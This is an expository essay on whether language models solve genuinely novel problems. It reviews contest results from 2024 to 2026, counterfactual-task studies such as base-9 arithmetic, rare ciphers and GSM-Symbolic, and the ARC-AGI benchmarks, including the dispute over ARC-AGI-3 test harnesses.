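Grading only the final answer also gives credit for lucky guesses and for bad arguments that reach the correct answer. This is a bigger problem in mathematics, where the answer may be a single number, than in programming, where a wrong method seldom passes hundreds of hidden tests.

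Reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the progress. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes two models trained on 22,000 selected problems. The smaller one learned first from worked reasoning that other models had generated, then by reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2025 informatics Olympiad rose from 130 points to 291. A harness that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined different solutions raised its score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The larger model reached 502, although its extra training was imitation alone. Imitation can evidently produce strong results when the examples contain long chains of reasoning and not just finished programs.

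### The scores from 2024 to 2026

Google's system reached silver-medal level at the 2024 mathematical Olympiad by solving four of the six problems. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, it needed two to three days of computation, while students have four and a half hours per sitting.

In June 2025 the sceptics still had good evidence. LiveCodeBench Pro, a continually updated collection of problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the informatics Olympiad, came with a study in which Olympiad medallists examined the models' failures line by line. Without outside tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. It was a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning had not removed the difficulty. The study attributed high scores mostly to precise coding and the use of tools, and found models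 weak at spotting the key observation needed to solve a problem.

A month later, AI systems from Google and OpenAI crossed the gold-medal threshold at the mathematical Olympiad, which Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported as a first. The developer Simon Willison noted that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving Problems 1 to 5 and failing Problem 6. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, but OpenAI took no part in the official event and arranged its own marking.

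AI systems improved just as fast at programming. At the informatics Olympiad, OpenAI's system went from the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 to the 98th in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, St. Petersburg State University finished first with 11 of the 12 problems (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12. Google's Gemini solved 10, which Google DeepMind (2025) calculated would have earned second place. Gemini's ten included Problem C, a difficult optimisation task that no university team solved, according to Breuer's *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025).

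OpenAI's entry used two models. In the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 got 11 problems right, and the experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. The number of attempts matters no more to the broad claim than o3's costs did.

By the summer of 2026, the best systems had matched or beaten the best contestants. At the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and no human finalist solved Problems C or E. The system had no internet access. It was stuck on Problems D and E for more than two hours, then solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company could not have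 solved most of these problems.

At the mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai that July, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had to answer within a time limit and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. In an unofficial test of his own, the investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models and reported 42 out of 42 for each.

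At the informatics Olympiad in August 2026, a version of Ginsburg's larger model prepared for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms that the best human score was 498.27, by the Chinese contestant Xu Qiwen. The ICPC has no result for 2026 yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the finals as 15 to 20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

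### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold

Few people who followed the field closely expected this so soon. In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or come in jumps. They looked for a prediction on which they differed and chose whether an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, put the probability at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

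The gold came in July 2025, five months before the deadline. Yudkowsky's forecast was better by only a factor of two, which is weak evidence about who was right in the wider argument. Both had thought a gold unlikely but not impossible. Anyone who accepted the broad claim and regarded Olympiad problems as new types of problem would have had to consider it impossible.

After the 2025 contest, the next milestone for AI systems was a perfect score. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes Alexander Wang, a student with three gold medals, who put the chance of an AI system achieving one the following year at "50-50", and two systems did.

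### Are contest problems only new instances?

The contest results are strong evidence against the idea that language models merely recite solutions. A sceptic can still reply that the problems are new instances of types on which the models have trained heavily. Contest setters draw on a shared stock of methods, and Codeforces sorts its problems into more than 20 kinds of algorithm. On this view, a model trained on 22,000 contest problems should do well on new ones.

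Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to support the reply, since it was the only one that Google's and OpenAI's systems failed to solve. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column.

The natural first idea is to leave the diagonal bare. In a grid of 4 by 4 this takes six tiles, three above the diagonal and three below. But five are enough, if the bare squares (shown as dots) go elsewhere:

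```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

On the full grid, the diagonal pattern takes 4,048 tiles. A larger version of the pinwheel pattern, which uses the fact that 2025 is 45 × 45, takes only 2,112. A proof that no arrangement does better can use a theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935. It implies that from any row of 2,025 different numbers, one can pick out a rising sequence of length a and a falling sequence of length b, with a × b at least 2,025, so a + b is at least 90. Applying this to the positions of the bare squares shows that any arrangement needs at least 2,025 + a + b − 3 tiles, which is at least 2,112.

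The solution therefore used old ideas, and the hard part was to abandon the diagonal. This resembles Roitblat's insight problems, and he could fairly have cited the failure as evidence for his view. But 569 of the 630 students, who are among the world's best young mathematicians, also scored zero on Problem 6, and only six solved it completely. A machine's failure on it may therefore mean only that the problem is hard. Tests that make small changes to well-known problems are better at separating unfamiliarity from difficulty.

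The perfect scores of 2026 show that AI systems no longer reliably fail the hardest Olympiad problem of a given year. They don't show that a system would have found the pinwheel unaided, because the 2026 problems were different. Testing current models on the 2025 problem would prove little now that its solution is widely available.

*冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易), describes an informal test of three models on a Codeforces problem from November 2026. The problem was five days old and later than all three models' cutoffs. Of the 519 contestants, only the winner of the round had solved it, after almost 110 minutes of the two-hour contest.

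The problem is a game in which each of two players has a set of pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player may pass or strike one of the opponent's pieces with one of their own. The smaller piece leaves the board, or both leave if they are equal. Whoever runs out of pieces first loses. A program has to determine who wins if both play perfectly, for sets so large that it can't try every move.

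OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after about twelve and a half minutes, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon after fifteen and a half. Both models found that the player with the largest piece wins, because nothing can remove it, and that if the largest pieces are equal in size, the player with more of them wins. The program needs a finer analysis only when the players tie on both counts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools in that run, returned a command to write a brute-force program that would check its guess, instead of a solution.

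The outlet found no errors when it tested the two programs against brute force on ten thousand small games. It didn't submit them to Codeforces, though, and for large games it could check only that the two programs agreed. The comparison with the contestants is also inexact, because they had seven problems in the two hours and each model had one. Even so, the winning rule was presumably not in any training data, so the models had to find it.

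Whether this game counts as a new type of problem depends on how finely one sorts problems. This particular game had no precedent, but it fits the familiar category of "a two-player game with a hidden winning rule", and most contest problems fit some category that broad. A sceptic who sorts problems this broadly can still claim that AI systems cannot solve novel ones, but must then sort the 2023 problems the same way. GPT-4 had probably read many easy Codeforces problems, so by that standard the later easy ones were also familiar, yet it solved only 12% of them. Familiarity with the type of problem was not enough for success in 2023, so it can't fully explain success in 2026. Some of the gain must come from how the systems work on a problem, such as trying approaches, testing them and discarding the ones that fail.

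Preparation for contests doesn't fully explain these results either. Ginsburg's system had specialised training, but OpenAI says it did not train its systems for each particular competition.

The reply's strongest point is that in every contest, someone has already solved each problem. They chose it because it has a reasonably short solution and judged that a contestant could find that solution within hours using known methods. A contestant, human or machine, can therefore rule out any approach that seems to need a long new theory. Mathematicians working on an unpublished lemma or an open problem may not know whether the statement is true.

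## Familiar problems with the details changed

To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, some researchers have altered problems that models already solve. They keep the reasoning a problem requires and change the names, the numbers or one rule, then see whether accuracy falls. If the altered version is no harder than the usual one, a fall suggests that the model was relying partly on having seen the usual one. Much of the argument over these experiments is about whether the altered versions are harder.

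### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven pairs of tasks, each with a familiar version and an altered one, and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all models from the first half of 2023. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks because each one changes a usual convention. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where 10 comes straight after 8.

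Adding 25 and 36 follows the same procedure in base 9 as in base 10, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 5 + 6 makes one ten with 1 left over, so we write 1, carry 1 and get 61. In base 9, it makes one nine with 2 left over, so we write 2, carry 1 and get 62.

GPT-4 got 100% of the sums right in base 10 and 23% in base 9. When the researchers told it to think step by step, its score in base 9 rose to 39%. They also checked that it had understood the instruction, by asking which number follows a given one in base 9. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the gap. GPT-4's scores on some of the other tasks, again with step-by-step reasoning, fell too:

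| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a Python program prints | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | A different rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61% |
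| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |

The scores in other number bases suggest that familiarity is the cause. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38% in base 11. It also did far worse in base 9 than in base 8, even though base 9 is closer to base 10.

In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. This counts against the broad claim, because a model that could only reproduce sums from its training data would have gained little from the examples. The improvement was levelling off by 16 examples, and accuracy was still lower than in base 10, but most of the original gap had closed without further training.

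Wu and colleagues admit that the two versions may differ slightly in difficulty, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. They suspect that people would also do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure, but not if they had time to reason and revise. They did not test any people, so the study can't show that GPT-4's losses were larger than a person's would have been.

### Common and rare ciphers

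Language models learn by predicting each next word from the words before it, a process called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained this way should do better at tasks that are common in text, and better when the correct answer is a likely string of words. They expected this even for tasks in which likelihood has no bearing on the answer.

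Shift ciphers make a good test. Each letter of a message moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "dbu" with a shift of 1 and "ecv" with a shift of 2. The same method decodes all 25 possible shifts, but only three are common on the internet. People use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

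GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences encoded with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Its wrong answers could be fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

Difficulty can't explain this result, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words.

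GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. When it sorted numbers, where both directions are common, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order was not in itself the problem.

McCoy and colleagues explicitly declined to conclude from the low cipher scores that language models cannot solve ciphers. They claimed instead that some tasks are harder for the models than others. They used plain prompts and acknowledged that better prompting can raise accuracy substantially.

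A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the work on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They reported that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. GPT-4 had scored 76% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% when it used the second letters. On the same tasks, o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

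Some of the effect came back when the tasks were harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview again sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote much more reasoning for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than for the common ones, even where its scores were nearly equal. The unfamiliar versions evidently took more work, but the model could usually do them.

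### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

GSM8K is a popular collection of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because it is public, models may have read the answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 of its questions and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also made some questions shorter or longer.

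One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call:

| Version | Price of the call | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | 60 × 0.60 | $36 |
| Standard | $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31 |
| One clause added | The same, falling again to $0.30 after 25 minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 | $24 |
| Two clauses added | The same, with 25% off any bill over $10 | 24 × 0.75 | $18 |

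Changing only the numbers in a problem does not change the steps needed to solve it. For instance, at $0.70 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.40 a minute for the next 50, the total cost in the standard version is 10 × 0.70 + 50 × 0.40 = $27.

The best-known alteration adds an irrelevant fact. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

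These are the scores of four of the models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. Their results from changing the names and numbers in questions only weakly support this. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran that part of the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models' performance changed by a statistically significant amount. The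 new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for four of these changes.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already conceded that the differences they reported would not be significant under other statistical assumptions. But they argued that the usual assumptions don't suit the question, because someone who understands a problem should get every version of it right, so any variation between versions is a bad sign.

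Results on the longer questions are hard to interpret, because more steps mean more chances to make a mistake. One would expect a schoolchild's score to fall on them too. o1-preview's score barely moved.

The irrelevant clauses are better evidence because they caused the largest falls and add no steps to the correct solution. Długosz and colleagues did not retest them. In another of these questions, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the model must work out what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

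Some of the clauses could mislead careful human readers too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Pupils learn that the details in a word problem usually matter, so some would probably subtract the donated items, as both o1 models did. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people's answers to such simple questions would vary very little, but they give no human scores on the altered versions.

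### Puzzles of growing size

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

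The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was length. A move takes about ten tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, so 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the limit for several of the models was 64,000. Long answers also accumulate slips. If a model gets each token right with probability p and never corrects itself, the chance of T correct tokens in a row is

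P(all correct) = p^T

With p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, that is about 37%.

Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat for k people, where k is 3 or less, can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across. The limit for a three-person boat is therefore five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more and counted every answer to them as a failure.

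They later dropped those cases, along with towers of more than 12 disks, but their main finding still held. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their output limit. Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well short of that limit, and suggested that they were choosing to cut long answers short. That could explain why a list of moves was unfinished, but not why it contained an illegal move near the start.

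Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues responded to a similar suggestion, that models should have tools, by noting that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. If so, writing one doesn't show originality, but their own study is also a weaker test of novelty, because a model that knows the method and loses its place at move 40 has failed to carry out a long, familiar procedure.

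The River Crossing results are more direct evidence about familiarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That is plausible, but River Crossing also offers more choices at each step.

### Retests in 2026

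At least one newer model copes better with irrelevant facts. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) reused the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic and added her own irrelevant sentences in increasing amounts. She counted a model as collapsing when its accuracy dropped below 80% of its normal level. Of the four models she tested, GPT-4o mini collapsed under these additions, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them well. Her sentences may have been less misleading than the one about the small kiwis. All four models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of objecting.

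Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on two flagship GPT models in which researchers replaced statements with equivalent ones, for example changing "the lamp is in front of the chair" to "the chair is behind the lamp". Scores were 93% to 96% when the researchers repeated the same prompt, and 80% to 84% when they reworded every statement. Reordering the statements made much less difference.

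In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), shuffling the clauses of a logic problem did lower reasoning models' accuracy. In the same experiments, repeating 50 clauses under new names made a problem about as hard as adding 50 different ones did, and the models rarely detected the repetition.

These studies show that rewording can still lower recent models' accuracy somewhat. Nobody appears to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on base 9, the rare ciphers or the original kiwi question.

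### What a fall in accuracy can show

A fall from 100% to 23% shows that much of the original score depended on the usual form of the task, but not that 23% is the most the model could achieve. To establish that limit, researchers would have to show that the score stayed low when the model had worked examples or more time to reason, and that later models failed too. Instead, GPT-4 reached 88% in base 9 after seeing examples, and o1-preview, a later model, was nearly perfect on acronyms. Later models may have trained on the published tests, but that can't explain the base 9 result, because the same model improved when it was given examples.

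High scores on altered problems would not refute the broad claim either. Wu and colleagues note that base 9 addition is not a novel concept, and a cipher with a shift of 2 is a new instance of a very old type. Machines could solve both, and the easy programming problems that GPT-4 also failed, without contradicting the broad claim. Testing that claim requires puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out from scratch.

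## The ARC puzzles, built so that memory does not help

In 2019, Chollet published a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) alongside his paper defining intelligence as efficiency. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. The set is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and has two successors. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, maintains all three tests and holds yearly contests on them.

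In its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation explains how it tries to make memory useless. It keeps the puzzles for official scoring secret, so there are no published solutions to learn. Every puzzle is different, and a handful of examples is far too little data for ordinary training. The puzzles contain no words and rely on basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry rather than school knowledge, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain a failure.

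### A small puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Here is a smaller one, invented for illustration. B is blue, R is red, G is green, and a dot is an empty cell.

```
Example 1        Example 2         Test

B B . .          G . R R           R . . B .
. . . R          . . R R           . . B B B
                 G . . .           R . . . .
                                   . . R . G

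Output: B B      Output: R R R     Output: ?
```

The first output has two cells. That length could come from the number of shapes in the first input, the number of colours, or the number of cells in the larger shape, since all three are two. The output might be blue because the larger shape is blue, or because the top left corner is.

The second example shows which of these guesses are right. Its input has three shapes and two colours, and the largest shape has four cells. The output has three cells, so its length matches the number of shapes. The input's top left corner is green but the output is red, so the colour comes from the largest shape. The test grid has five shapes and the largest is blue, so the answer is a row of five blue cells.

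Having solved other puzzles would help someone guess what to look for, such as shapes and sizes, but would not tell them this rule. They can also check a guess against the examples without knowing the answer to the test. A solver who suspects that the number of colours matters, for instance, would find that this rule fails on the second example.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, which fits Roitblat's description of machines searching a space that people have structured. Progress was then slow until 2024, when the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% according to ARC Prize (2024), or 53.5% according to the later *ARC-AGI-3* report. The main advance was test-time training, in which the system further adjusts a trained model's internal numbers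 on each puzzle's examples before answering.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. Chollet said its results, though expensive to produce, were signs of fluid intelligence. The foundation still counts o1 and o3 as the first language models to adapt to puzzles unlike those they had trained on. As late as March 2026, models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, although they had become much larger. This supports Chollet's low opinion of language models that lack such reasoning.

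ARC-AGI-2 followed on 24 March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence or treating a shape as a symbol for something else. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles to check that every puzzle could be solved. The average time was about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
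| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | not reported |

The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025). Contest programs, unlike commercial models, have to run without internet access and, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, on a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. These limits make the rise from 24% to 91% in a year more impressive. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

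Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that used an openly available language model and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle. Each writes a short program to turn the inputs into the outputs, and tests it. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. On the puzzle above, a program that counted colours would pass the first example but fail the second, so the system would have to try something else.

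### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go", to keep out learned knowledge. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation uses half of the hidden games, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other half for the contest.

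The foundation also had a practical test of whether two games were different enough. If each game took a 100-line program to solve, for example, and a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both, the designers regarded the games as too similar. The test is lenient because it excludes only near copies. Two games that shared 40% of their solution would need a combined program of about 160 lines, so they would pass.

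Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people finished each one. A typical person does not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

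### Scoring by number of actions

The score measures how many actions a system needs. For each level it compares the system with the median person among those who completed the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the system 20, the score is (10/20)², or 25%. If the system needed 100, the score is 1%. A cap slightly above 100% stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

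Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, which makes 15 in total. Suppose the median person needs 10 actions on every level, and a system completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, so its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) ÷ 15 = 11.25%

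Low scores thus understate how far a system got. But a system that completed only the first level of every such game at human speed would still score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5%, so it either rarely completed a level or did so very slowly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
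| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The May score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal. All six scores were obtained under ARC Prize's standard test conditions. Claude Opus 5 had also reached 30.2% by late July.

Until the summer, ARC-AGI-3 was probably the best evidence for the broad claim. Models that wrote software and proved theorems could hardly play games that members of the public worked out in minutes. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". A sceptic could reasonably have said that the model was familiar with mathematics but not with these games.

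### How GPT-6 Astra played

That argument became much harder to make in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those figures come from the more favourable of two test conditions, in which the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next.

Leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected that an AI system that finished a game would still need far more exploration than a person.

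Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It wrote down each game's mechanics in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game, coloured bars grow and shrink when the player clicks on certain cells. The note "14+=(59,11)" meant that clicking on the cell at those coordinates lengthened the bar of colour 14. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a three-step plan. Nobody had told the model which cells were controls, so it had to find out by acting and watching.

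In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while it played. For a maze with guards, the model began with a program that found routes, then wrote others for combat and the guards' patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize did not compare this trial with human results because its human testers did not have these tools.

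At least on a small scale, the model did what Larson thought machines could not do when it met an unexplained effect, proposed a rule to account for it and tested the rule. The games are simple worlds with few possible causes, so this does not refute his argument about scientific discovery. It counts more against his broader point about common sense, because working out what an unfamiliar button does is an everyday case of abduction.

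Astra was efficient with actions but not with money. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Chollet's formula counts experience, and by that measure Astra did better than people, if we ignore everything it had learned before the test.

### 62.7% or 99.9%

The two test conditions used the same model with different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model has to select what to carry forward in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise a long history instead of losing it.

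| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, after examining GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 grids would fill the record. With reasoning kept and old material summarised, Sol's score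 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argued that the 99.9% was due largely to the harness. Her best evidence, in the bottom row of the table, is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. She also pointed out that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

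More generally, ARC Prize prefers a plain interface because a harness can include its human designers' thinking. Before launch, it asked researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. The harness had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. The foundation also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with only its own notes.

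OpenAI responds that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both preserve it. A test that discards the reasoning therefore measures the model in a setup that hardly anyone uses. Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowing general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

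The higher figure is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. The adapter adds no information about the games, since everything it preserves came from the model or the screen. The lower figure also measures how well a model can write notes to work from after it loses the rest of its earlier context. Measuring that skill is useful for ranking companies' models, but working out an unfamiliar game doesn't normally depend on it.

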